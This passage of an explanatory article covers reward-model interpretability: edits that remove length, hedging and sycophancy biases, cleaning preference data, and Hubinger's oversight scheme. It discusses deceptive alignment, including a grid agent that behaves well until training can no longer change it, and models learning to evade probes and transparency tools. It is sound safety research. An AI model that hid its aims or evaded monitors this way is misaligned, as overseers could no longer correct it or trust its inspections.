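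In DeBERTa, the edit reduced the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so part of the correlation may come from score offsets between prompts, which don't affect training. A stricter test compares 64 answers to the same question. On mathematics problems, the average correlation within a question fell from 0.297 to almost zero, so the edit removed a preference for longer answers that training or selection could have exploited.

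The reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared them with direct wrong answers, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. After an edit along the hedging direction, the phrase lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points in any model and slightly raised it in two.

The hedging direction in Nadaf's preprint raised the score of an older Skywork model. Both results could be right because the models differ, but the newer direction is easier to interpret because its pairs keep the answer identical and change only the hedge.

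Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one on one set of general-knowledge questions. After the edit, it did so 74% of the time on questions whose answers it ranked correctly, but only 23% of the time on questions it got wrong. The activation evidently contained some information about the model's reliability, which the general penalty on hedging had masked.

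Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, both with the length edit alone and with all the edits combined. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss was below five points, a lenient limit because five points also separated the top five models on the leaderboard. DeBERTa scored only 26.4% before the edits, close to guessing on this benchmark, so it had little accuracy to lose. Without DeBERTa, the combined edits lowered the mean by about one point.

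The benefit to the selected answers was also small. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the length edit raised mean accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four moved by 0.2 points or less. On open-ended prompts, an automatic judge that adjusts for length slightly favoured the edited model's choices for four of the reward models. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the edited model's choices won only 46% of the time.

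### How strong the edit should be

The right strength differs between models. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They then correlated the confidence level of that version with whether the model had identified the correct answer without the statement. A well-calibrated reward model should score the high-confidence version highest mainly on questions where it can identify the correct answer.

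| Correlation | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

At full strength, the edit doubled Skywork-Qwen-8B's calibration but cut Skywork-Llama-8B's by almost two thirds. According to the team, Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured confident statements whether or not they were justified, while the Llama-based models' preference for confidence already reflected the models' knowledge. Deleting the direction from a Llama-based model therefore removes useful information.

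A person can't determine the right value of α from the direction alone. They have to test several strengths on each reward model, using questions with known answers. Overall accuracy may not reveal a problem. For example, Skywork-Llama-8B scored 89.4% on RewardBench 2 both before and after a confidence edit.

### Why sycophancy resisted the same edit

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is 12". For questions that the reward models answered correctly without a suggestion, they preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24% of the time (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% of the time (DeBERTa).

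The team built an agreement direction from pairs of answers that agreed or disagreed with the user, then removed it, much as Nadaf had proposed for the older Skywork model. The results below are unweighted averages over four sets of questions. Harmful agreement means accepting a wrong suggestion on a question the model would otherwise get right. Helpful agreement means accepting a correct suggestion on a question it would otherwise get wrong.

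| Before → after the edit | Harmful agreement | Helpful agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

Every model lost more helpful agreement than harmful agreement. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, harmful agreement on the mathematics questions even rose, from 76% to 89%.

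Suppose, for example, that a reward model adds one point to any answer that agrees with the user. With no suggestion from the user, it scores the right answer to question A half a point above the wrong one, and the wrong answer to question B half a point above the right one. The extra point creates an error when the user suggests the wrong answer to A, and corrects one when the user suggests the right answer to B. Removing the point fixes the error on A but brings back the error on B.

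To keep one effect and remove the other, the person would need a direction that distinguishes agreeing with a correct user from agreeing with a mistaken one. The team trained simple classifiers to look for such directions. On final activations, the classifiers distinguished verbose answers from concise ones with scores of 0.84 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. For the two kinds of agreement, the scores were only 0.49 to 0.77.

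Fein and colleagues therefore call sycophancy a high-complexity bias, meaning one that resists a simple linear correction. The label describes only how the bias responded to this procedure, so a correction at an earlier layer or one that uses several directions might still work.

The edit might still be worthwhile if the reward model answers most questions correctly by itself. The small reduction in harmful agreement would then apply to many questions, and the larger loss of helpful agreement to few. Whether the edit helps overall also depends on how often users are right, which contrast pairs can't show.

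The team also measured a position bias. DeBERTa gave higher scores to the last option, and the newer models to the first. Removing position directions corrected much of DeBERTa's bias in multiple-choice questions but usually had little effect on the newer models. All five models also gave somewhat higher scores to text that was more predictable to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a common language model, than to other language models (correlations of 0.18 to 0.37). The researchers think one global edit can't remove this bias because style is entangled with content.

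### Choosing edits to the reward direction

In Fein's procedure, the person decides which bias to correct. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) automates part of this choice. The person names the attributes in advance, including length, formatting, hedging and sycophancy, and a modified sparse autoencoder reserves one feature for each. It learns these features from natural differences, such as word counts, and from rewrites that increase or decrease one attribute at a time.

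For each attribute, the software computes C, the covariance between the activation and the strength z of the attribute's feature. It then changes the weights of the last layer to

w' = w − λ [(w·C) / (C·C)] C

If C has length 1, this is Fein's formula with λ in place of α. The choice of C has a simple justification. The covariance between the score and z is w·C, and with λ = 1 the edit makes it zero:

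w'·C = w·C − [(w·C) / (C·C)] (C·C) = 0

The edited score then has no linear relation to the feature on the data used to compute C. Deleting the feature's own dictionary direction d only makes w'·d = 0, so the score can still depend on other directions that may also vary with length.

With one edit per dataset, covariance directions raised average accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on three benchmarks, while dictionary directions raised it by at most 0.6 points on each. Deleting the direction of a "length" feature found in a dictionary may therefore not remove the length bias.

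The software chooses each λ by finding the edit that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It can do this without knowing which answers people preferred. A version that combines several edits gave these averages over five reward models:

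| Benchmark | Original | Best retraining baseline | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict is the most striking, but it only raises average accuracy to about 50%. The test pairs answers so that style and human preference conflict, so the original models did worse than chance. The edits mostly removed a misleading signal, and three of the five models remained below 50%. All three benchmarks focus on such biases, so they provide little evidence about cases where a longer or better-formatted answer really is better. The limit on held-out accuracy only partly protects those cases.

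Liu and colleagues also trained two small policies on the original and edited versions of one reward model. The first policy's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original, but only to 285 with the edited version. The second's grew from 301 to 318 words with the original and shrank to 291 with the edited version. An AI judge rated the first policy's answers as better with the edited version than with the original, and the second's as about equal. It also found both policies less sycophantic with the edited version.

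This is compatible with the resistance Fein and colleagues found, because the judge rated sycophancy in ordinary answers and the experiment didn't test whether the policies had also become less willing to accept a user's correct suggestion. The policy test used the reward model whose accuracy had improved most on all but one benchmark, so the effect on other policies may be smaller.

### Holding neurons at their median values

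CIRM, an April 2026 method from Shinoda and colleagues, intervenes earlier in the network by fixing selected neurons at their median values. It targets five properties of an answer: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Later layers process the changed activations, so editing the final weights could not reproduce the effect exactly.

The chosen settings affect about 21,000 neurons in a reward model with 2 billion parameters and 1,900 in one with 7 billion, less than 2% of the neurons in each model. Fixing a neuron's value also removes any other information the neuron carries.

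Their opening example is a question about why leaves change colour. A long, well-formatted answer that invents an "autumn hormone" scores −3.0312, and a short correct answer scores −3.0468. CIRM changes the scores to −3.1250 and −3.0625, which puts the correct answer first. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the predicted preference for the false answer falls from 50.4% to 48.4%, so the reward model barely separates the two answers either before or after the correction.

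A much cruder correction, which subtracts a thousandth of a point from the reward for every character, had a larger effect on the 7-billion-parameter model. On pairs where the shorter answer was better, this penalty raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1%, while CIRM raised it by only 0.1 percentage points. But on easy pairs where the better answer also had the richer style, the penalty lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 82.4%, while CIRM raised it to 89.0%. CIRM mostly avoids the penalty's side effects, perhaps partly because it changes so little.

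The effect on policies was clearer. The team used the reward models to label preference pairs and trained two policies directly on those pairs. CIRM raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of policy and reward model. Without the adjustment, it raised the win rate in three of the four. Accuracy on the reward model benchmarks didn't predict these results well, so anyone who edits a reward model should also test a policy trained on the edited scores.

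### Cleaning the preference data

Editing a finished reward model does not change the data that caused the fault. If developers continue training on those data, as in Hubinger's scheme, the reward model could learn the fault again along a different direction. *SAFER* instead uses the findings to clean the data and trains a new reward model.

The team trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerning safety. It then fitted a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, and for each feature compared the total strength on chosen and rejected answers:

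s = (chosen − rejected) / (chosen + rejected + constant)

A positive s means that the feature is stronger in the answers people chose, such as refusals of harmful requests. GPT-4o gave its top relevance rating to 32 of the features with the largest positive or negative values. In a separate check, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating to more than 80% of 500 randomly chosen features. One person could also read the texts behind 32 features directly, which would keep this step within the definition of unaided oversight.

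The software then gives each preference pair a safety score. For each answer, it adds the strengths of the features linked to safe behaviour, subtracts those linked to unsafe behaviour, and divides by the answer's length. The pair's score is the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's. A low score can mean the label is wrong, so the team removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained again.

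| Score on the RewardBench safety tests | 1-billion model | 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| 4% removed at random | 92.97 | 94.32 |
| 4% with the lowest safety scores removed | 94.20 | 96.46 |

Chat scores didn't fall. The 4% figures are the best of five tested amounts, so they probably overstate the gain somewhat. Still, the targeted method beat random removal at every amount in both models. Removing more pairs brought no further improvement, which *SAFER* attributes to the loss of rare boundary cases that help the reward model generalise. For example, a low-scoring pair may contain a reasonable answer to a request that only sounds dangerous.

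The paper shows that someone able to alter the preference data could also use the same ranking to weaken a reward model's safety judgements while barely changing its general chat scores. Developers therefore need to control who can change the data, and to test safety separately from general quality.

### Starting over or training on the findings

All these corrections leave open how often the person's findings should influence training. At one extreme, the person inspects only the finished model, and the developers discard it if it fails. This is Olah's "mulligan". *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), posted under Hubinger's username, gives Olah's four benefits of interpretability in order of importance, starting with catching problems before deployment.

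Starting over helps less when training produces the fault more often. Suppose half of all training runs produce a faulty model, and the transparency tools miss one faulty model in ten but never reject a sound one. Developers who start over until a model passes will end up with a faulty one 9% of the time (0.05 / 0.55). If 90% of runs produce the fault, they will end up with a faulty one 47% of the time (0.09 / 0.19) and will need more than five runs on average.

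Retraining from scratch on the same data is therefore a poor way to fix a fault that comes from the data, such as DeBERTa's preference for length. Developers would also have to change the data or the method, and they can use the inspection to decide what to change. Using the inspection this way is already a form of feedback, but it goes through people and happens only once per training run.

At the other extreme, training reduces whatever the tools detect, as in relaxed adversarial training. Hubinger doubted that the tools would withstand a model already trying to defeat them, and thought that preventing deception would probably require checks during training. But he also worried that training on the results might lead a model to overfit the oversight signal. It could learn to produce acceptable readings while the underlying fault remains. In the example above, the tools' miss rate would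 then rise above one in ten, possibly without anyone noticing.

A middle option is to inspect the model regularly during training without using the readings as a training target. Hubinger calls this intermittent oversight in another of his eleven schemes, and says the checks must be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears. Training then does not directly reward the model for changing the readings, although developers who keep adjusting their method until a check passes create a weaker incentive to change them.

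### A probe that remained accurate after training

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model, to invent fewer facts, using readings of a model's activations as the reward. They fitted probes, which are small classifiers on activations, to detect claims that were probably false. When a probe flagged a claim, the policy could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes estimated whether the retraction or correction had solved the problem, and the researchers trained the policy on those estimates.

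Probes are appealing partly because they are cheaper. Computing rewards over 300 training steps cost the team about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, the grader whose judgements the probes had learned to imitate.

The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections while the policy was writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from resolving the flagged claims themselves.

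The team then tested whether training had made the reward probes less reliable. The policy generated 32 responses for each flagged claim, and the team used the probes to choose the best one. The success rate was essentially the same whether the probes read the activations of the original model or those of the trained policy. The policy had apparently learned to give better responses without learning to mislead the probes.

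This is encouraging, but the experiment made evasion difficult. During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text. The policy could change the text but not how the frozen copy represented it, so it gained nothing by altering its own activations. The reward also included checks that the text was readable and relevant. The comparison of activations used one training run and one behaviour, and Gemini both supplied the probes' training labels and graded the results. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the common concern that a model trained against a monitor will learn to evade it, and say that further optimisation might cause this.

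The frozen copy works because what is being judged is text, which a second network can read. In Hubinger's setup, a person instead gives feedback on the reward model's own internals. A frozen copy of the reward model would show only how the old version computed its score, so the person has to inspect the network being trained. If training then reduces whatever the person's tool detects, the network can meet that target by changing how it represents the fault.

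As a precaution, developers could use some tools for feedback and keep others for a final check, just as they hold back test data. For example, they might train against a probe for apologies, then check whether deleting apologies from real drafts still lowers the scores. The two methods can fail in different ways, because changing how the network represents an apology would not by itself stop the apology from affecting the score.

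## Checking for planning, long-term aims and deception

A reward model's preference for long answers or flattery affects its scores, so a person who suspects one can check with a few test answers. Hubinger's scheme also requires the person to keep deceptive or catastrophic behaviour from developing in the reward model or the agent, and such behaviour may have no observable effect during training. An agent that behaves well only to avoid being changed would pass every test of its answers, however carefully the person had removed biases from its reward model.

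Hubinger suggests verifying that the reward model performs no optimisation of its own and that the agent is myopic, since both properties might be easier to check than deception. He takes the check on the reward model from "microscope AI", another of his eleven schemes, in which people train a network only to predict data, stopping if they find it optimising, and then study what it learned.

### What counts as internal optimisation

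Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it meets their definition of an optimiser, which requires an internal search guided by an explicit objective.

Two reward models for the bank could give the same score to every draft a person tries, even though only one of them optimises. The first adds points for answering the question and subtracts points for blaming the customer. The second, which optimises, compares several candidate replies to find the best one the agent could have written, then scores the actual draft by how close it comes to that reply.

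A network can search even if it outputs only scores. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a network that searches a tree of possible future states to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. Its designers built the search in, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar procedure.

The definition is hard to apply to a real network. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, and that neural networks are difficult to interpret. In 2020 Hubinger added that it may not be possible to separate optimising from modelling the world. To predict the best action for someone in a given situation, a network probably has to run some kind of optimisation. A reward model that scores financial advice may need this ability, so the check could reject a model that works well.

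### Whether a reward model would search

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when training favours search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Training has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on producing a network that does x bits of search whenever it runs, and divides the rest among N situations that each need different behaviour. Each situation then receives

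(P − f(x)) / N + x

The network's own search counts in full in every situation, while the direct contribution from training shrinks as N grows. Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 situations, the best value of x is 5, and search supplies 5 of the 102.5 bits for each situation. With 50 situations, the best value is 25, and search supplies 25 of the 32.5 bits. The paper warns that this model makes many questionable assumptions, so its results suggest a direction at most. They do support limiting a reward model to one domain, as Hubinger's scheme does.

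The reward model's task also requires little planning. The model scores an existing answer, and its loss on each preference pair depends only on that pair. An ordinary reward model also computes its score in one pass through its layers, which limits how long it can search. Hubinger and colleagues expect that limiting computing time will discourage search and that being able to store intermediate results will encourage it.

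Other considerations make search more plausible. A reward model predicts human judgements, and the 2019 paper suggests that predicting people may require a process similar to their reasoning. A reward model could also inherit any planning ability that its underlying language model has. A generative reward model can write down intermediate results and compare alternatives over many sentences.

Some search therefore seems possible, especially in generative reward models. But searching for a better answer to help score the current one is different from having a long-term aim. When developers train a reward model and an agent together, the reward model could in principle influence its own future training through the agent, whose behaviour supplies later preference pairs. The usual loss doesn't encourage this, because each update doesn't account for how the scores will affect later pairs. Long-term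 aims are more likely to arise in the agent, if its training rewards actions for their later consequences.

Nadaf and Fein and colleagues inspected reward models for concepts and biases, so their results provide little evidence about whether those models search or have long-term aims.

### Why an agent might wait

Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a network that does what training rewards, but only to protect a different objective of its own. They illustrate it with an agent on a 3 by 3 grid. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B. The agent plays five episodes, and training can change it only in response to the first two. If it goes to B in either of these, training replaces its objective with reaching A.

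| Behaviour | Visits to B in five episodes |
|---|---|
| Goes to B in the first episode; training then changes its objective | 1 |
| Goes to A twice, then to B three times | 3 |

An agent that cares about all five episodes therefore does better by waiting. One that cares only about the current episode goes to B immediately, which reveals the fault so training can correct it. This is the main argument for checking that the agent is myopic.

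The example assumes that the agent knows all these rules. In general, the paper says deceptive alignment requires three things:

- The agent's objective extends beyond the next change to its weights.
- The agent has some model of what training selects for.
- The agent expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

The paper doesn't estimate how likely this combination is. It describes objectives that extend across updates as most plausible when the training task itself requires planning between episodes. A myopic agent wouldn't have such objectives, so the person wouldn't need to find out what it knows about its training.

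### Myopia per step and per episode

An episode is a stretch of behaviour that training treats as a unit, such as one conversation with a bank customer, and each message from the agent is a step. Suppose the agent has three possible opening messages, with these rewards:

| Opening message | This message | Rest of the conversation | Next conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |
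| Clarifying question | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Answer that omits a step, so the customer returns with an easy question | 4 | 3 | 10 |

An agent that is myopic per step considers only the first column of rewards, so it gives the general answer. An agent that is myopic per episode adds the first two columns, so it asks the clarifying question, for a total of 11. An agent that also counts the next conversation omits the step, for a total of 17.

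Per-step myopia would prevent the agent from omitting information to bring the customer back, but it would also prevent the agent from asking the useful question, so Hubinger worries that requiring such myopia would restrict the scheme to tasks with myopic rewards. Developers can partly avoid the problem by having people rate each message by how helpful they expect it to be later. The clarifying question could then receive a high reward immediately, and a per-step myopic agent would ask it. But people would have to foresee the value of each step, which becomes difficult in long tasks.

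The two kinds of myopia are the same when developers treat a whole answer as one step and the task ends with that answer. They differ for agents that take many actions before anyone can judge the result.

Hubinger thinks per-episode myopia could be much harder to verify than per-step myopia because it may be a less natural way for a network to behave. Per-step myopia is also easier to check in practice, because any sign that the agent chose a message for its later effects would count as a failure. A per-episode myopic agent is supposed to plan, so the person has to establish that its planning stops at the end of the conversation. The same internal mechanism could predict both the customer's next message and the customer's return tomorrow, so finding it wouldn't show whether the agent had passed.

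### What myopia leaves open

Training an agent on short-term rewards doesn't guarantee that the agent is myopic. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger describe a test that could reveal whether it is. The agent can press a button that gives it 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 points in the next. A myopic agent that maximises reward should press the button, while an agent that cares about later episodes should not.

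The test isn't conclusive, because a myopic agent may also refrain. Suppose the 10-point penalty applies instead to every episode after the thousandth, and the agent doesn't know which episode it is in. If it assigns probability p to already being past the thousandth, it expects to lose 10p points to the penalty now. It will refrain if p is above 10%, even though it cares only about the current episode. It may also refrain if it reasons that earlier versions of itself make the same choice. Refraining then gives up 1 point but goes together with avoiding a 10-point penalty, for a net gain of 9.

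An agent can also have a harmful myopic objective. In the extreme case, its only aim in each episode might be not to press the button. Xu and Hubinger note that any sequence of actions fits some myopic objective, so knowing that an agent is myopic never guarantees that it is safe. They think a myopic aim of doing well in training is unlikely to develop in practice, because it seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives.

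The larger problem for an overseer is that the essay doesn't define myopic cognition precisely. In the comments, Hubinger doubts that rewarding the right behaviour can produce myopic cognition, and expects training to need incentives based on the network's internals. Another commenter is more hopeful that current reinforcement learning would teach reward-seeking agents to take the immediate reward in suitable test environments. Even if that is right, an agent could learn this there without becoming myopic elsewhere.

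### Finding a plan and proving there is none

Researchers have found planning inside a small network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's designers gave it no explicit model of the game for predicting the results of its actions, but it behaved as if it planned ahead.

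The researchers proposed concepts that would be useful for planning in Sokoban, then looked for them in the agent's activations. They found internal plans for pushing boxes to targets. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. This last test matters because a probe could detect information about a future move that the agent never used to choose its present one.

This result makes Hubinger's checks more realistic, since it shows that people can find planning in a network that wasn't explicitly designed to plan. But the researchers were studying a small game whose rules they knew, and they had reason to expect planning. Someone inspecting a language model would have far more concepts to consider. If they tested a few and found nothing, the model might still plan using others.

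Hubinger's 2022 essay *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* distinguishes best-case transparency, which means understanding a chosen part of a model, from worst-case transparency, which means determining whether something exists anywhere in the model. Finding a plan in the Sokoban agent required only best-case transparency. Verifying that a reward model contains no optimisation requires worst-case transparency, because overlooking a single optimising mechanism makes the answer wrong.

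Tools that read activations also depend on the inputs. Suppose a reward model starts searching on only one prompt in 10,000. If someone examines its activations on 1,000 random prompts, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) that none of them triggers the search, in which case even perfect readings would miss it. They could examine the weights directly, but would need to understand what the network could do on untried inputs.

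Checking most of the network is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a search mechanism were equally likely to be in any of 1,000 parts, understanding 990 of them would leave a 1% chance of missing it. But people understand the simplest parts first, and a search mechanism may well be complicated, so the chance that it is in the remaining ten is higher than 1%.

A network's design can sometimes provide better evidence than inspection that a problem is absent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a table storing a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser. Such a table couldn't score new answers, but the 2022 essay suggests that developers could use less extreme restrictions to make networks easier to check. It also recommends auditing games, in which researchers have to find a problem that others have planted in a model. These games show how often a method misses faults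 of the kinds people plant, though natural faults may be harder to find.

According to the essay, it may be possible to detect reliably whether optimisation is present in models that aren't trying to evade the tools, but there had been little progress towards this as of 2022. The essay describes deceptive models as an even harder problem.

### When the model works against the tools

In 2020 Hubinger thought it quite plausible that transparency tools could catch an agent pursuing a mistaken proxy, such as red objects instead of doors, though he had doubts about using them on deceptive models. The agent that pursues red objects has no reason to hide this, so inspecting it involves only the ordinary difficulty of reading a network. A deceptive model might also respond to the inspection. Hubinger likewise describes Olah's "mulligan" as useful mainly when the model isn't trying to deceive the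 tools.

Checking for myopia is partly an attempt to avoid this contest. A commenter on the 2020 proposals asked what would happen if a model suddenly realised that its goals differed from people's and decided to hide this. Hubinger replied that the inspection would have to catch the model before then, while it isn't yet deceptive but will become so once it works out its situation. He acknowledged this could be quite difficult, and suggested verifying myopia because a myopic model should never conclude that deception is worthwhile. The exceptions in his later essay with Xu weaken that argument.

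Another response is that a model's internals are harder to fake than its behaviour, much as Hubinger argued in 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he used to believe this made interpretability a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks the argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools make serious errors even when a model isn't hiding anything. He doubts that either approach will make safeguards against superintelligent systems highly reliable, which he loosely defines as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

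Commenters on Nanda's essay debated how much of a model people would need to understand. One suggested that if people understood 99.9% of it, they could run only the part they understood and leave out whatever might be deceptive. Another replied that existing explanations of small parts of models account for only about 20 to 50% of those parts. A further objection was that even a nearly complete explanation might consist of many individually sensible rules whose combined effect nobody could predict.

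Opinions also differ on whether looking inside a model is the best use of effort. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that other methods will probably do better at almost anything people want from interpretability, especially countering deceptive alignment. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a talk hosted by the research non-profit FAR.AI, argues that methods relying only on a model's inputs and outputs have structural limits, and favours using its internal representations. One commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that a commercial model's internals may be more revealing than its answers, because companies put great effort into making the answers sound friendly.

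In the December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now prefers methods it can test on measurable tasks connected to safety. This change makes it easier to tell whether a tool works, but moves away from the complete understanding that would help someone show that a mechanism is absent.

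Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several safeguards, because its errors may differ from those of behavioural tests. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and inspection misses half. If their errors are independent, using both would miss 5%. If inspection misses every deceptive model that the behavioural tests miss, using both would still miss 10%. Their errors would be more likely to coincide if a model deliberately hid from both.

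## What a person working alone can and cannot check

There may not yet be tools that can rule out hidden plans in an agent. Michaud and colleagues argue that inspecting the reward model may work better, because an objective can be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. When a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know, he can predict that they will end up at the airport even though he can't predict any of the turns.

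Michaud and colleagues expect this difference to grow. They expect more capable agents to find more complicated ways to achieve what people want, while the objectives themselves stay about as complicated as they are now or become more so only slowly. They still think human objectives are too complex for people ever to write them all down. When an agent fails, reading the objective can also show whether the reward model was wrong or the agent learned badly from a correct one, which the agent's behaviour often doesn't reveal.

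### A simple objective in a large network

The argument is about how long it takes to describe an objective, but the person has to read the network that computes it, which can be complex even when the description is short. To score "get to the airport" from camera images, a network has to recognise an airport, tell the right terminal from the wrong one and notice that the car has stopped. Similarly, a network can't score replies by the standard "answer the customer's question correctly" without knowing a lot about banking.

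Michaud and colleagues didn't compare the complexity of their reward models with that of the agents. Their networks were small, while Nadaf's preprint mentions a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

The difference may not grow either. A correct proof is defined the same way in school algebra and research mathematics, but checking one takes far more knowledge in research mathematics. As agents attempt harder tasks, their reward models need more knowledge to distinguish good work from bad, even if what people want stays the same.

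The argument is more convincing for individual faults. A person can test a simple statement about an 8-billion-parameter network, such as "longer answers score higher", without understanding the rest of the network. Reward models also have a single output to trace back from. So one person can reasonably hope to confirm a particular fault, but showing that no serious faults remain takes much longer.

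### How long the work takes

Suppose, as a rough guess, that a person needs two minutes to read one feature's sample texts, or to read one answer and decide whether its score is reasonable.

| Task | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Read every feature in SARM's dictionary | 65,536 × 2 minutes | 2,185 hours |
| Patch all 64 parts of an 8-billion-parameter model on each of Nadaf's pairs | 695 × 30 minutes | 348 hours on one graphics processor |
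| Show that fewer than 1 in 100 answers get a badly wrong score | 299 × 2 minutes | 10 hours |
| Show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 do | 29,956 × 2 minutes | 1,000 hours |

Reading the dictionary, which covers only one layer, would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Reading a dictionary of the same size for each of 32 layers would take about 70,000 hours. In Hubinger's scheme, the reward model also changes during training. If developers updated it once a week, a person working 40 hours a week could read 1,200 features between updates, less than 2% of one dictionary. After an update, some of those features might respond to different texts.

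Paying for more processors makes patching faster. A hundred processors would finish the 695 preference pairs in about three and a half hours. But patching one part at a time misses backups, where the score falls only if two parts change together. The 64 parts form 2,016 combinations of two. At the same speed, testing them all would take one processor about 16 hours for one preference pair and about 11,000 hours for all 695.

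The last two rows of the table come from a short calculation. If a fraction p of answers get a badly wrong score, the chance that n random answers all look fine is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the person needs this chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The table assumes that the person would recognise any bad score and finds none. If they find one, they need about 47,000 answers to support the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 scores are bad. If they would recognise only half of the bad scores, they need twice as many answers as the table shows.

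The calculation also assumes that the answers in the sample resemble the ones that will matter. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that earns it an undeserved top score. Best-of-64 selection will pick such an answer 0.64% of the time (1 − 0.9999^64), nearly 64 times as often as it occurs. Training a policy on the scores can raise the rate much further. An earlier clean result may no longer apply once the policy changes, so the person has to keep sampling from it during training.

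### What sampling and ranking save

Random sampling is an efficient way to estimate how common something is. By checking 400 random features, a person can estimate the share of the dictionary's names that are wrong to within about five percentage points in 13 hours. Sampling is much worse at finding rare things. If ten of the 65,536 features are dangerous, there is a 94% chance that the sample contains none of them.

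Ranking the features lets the person start with the most promising ones. In SARM, they could multiply each feature's weight by its average strength and read the top 300 in ten hours. This is a good way to find faults that affect many answers. But a feature that is active in one answer in 100,000 will rank near the bottom, however many points it adds to that answer, and a policy could learn to activate it in every answer. Ranking by weight alone would move this feature up, along with many features that never matter in practice.

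Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, rank features by the model's mistakes. Their tool, SAEfarer, is for models that sort texts into categories, such as news articles into world, sports, business and technology. For each feature, it calculates how often the model misclassifies the texts that activate the feature. The user can also ask about one kind of mistake, such as technology articles that the model files under business.

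A person could rank a reward model's features by how often the model disagrees with people's choices when each feature is active. This would show where the model departs from the human labels, but it would miss errors that the labels share. If people and the reward model both prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, they agree, so the feature responsible gets a low rank.

### Naming a feature without knowing whether it should count

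Some faults are obvious once a person can see them. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a system that learns its reward for driving by watching a human driver. The brake indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, so the system learns to reward braking when the indicator is on. Anyone who discovered this would know it was wrong, because braking turns the light on and the light isn't a reason to brake.

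Suppose the bank's reward model adds two points when a draft advises the customer to pay off part of a mortgage early. The person uses transparency tools to find the feature, names it correctly and confirms the two points with counterfactual drafts. They still need a mortgage adviser to judge whether the model should add those points, because that depends on the customer's interest rate, the charges for early repayment and what else the customer could do with the money.

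The person may ask an adviser, since that still isn't help from the model. This stops working when the system knows something relevant that no available expert knows, which Paul Christiano calls the problem of informed oversight. The original example is an agent trained to make art that isn't copied. The overseer can't tell a new picture from a copy of an obscure one, but the agent knows which it has made. If both get the same rating and copying is easier, training favours copying.

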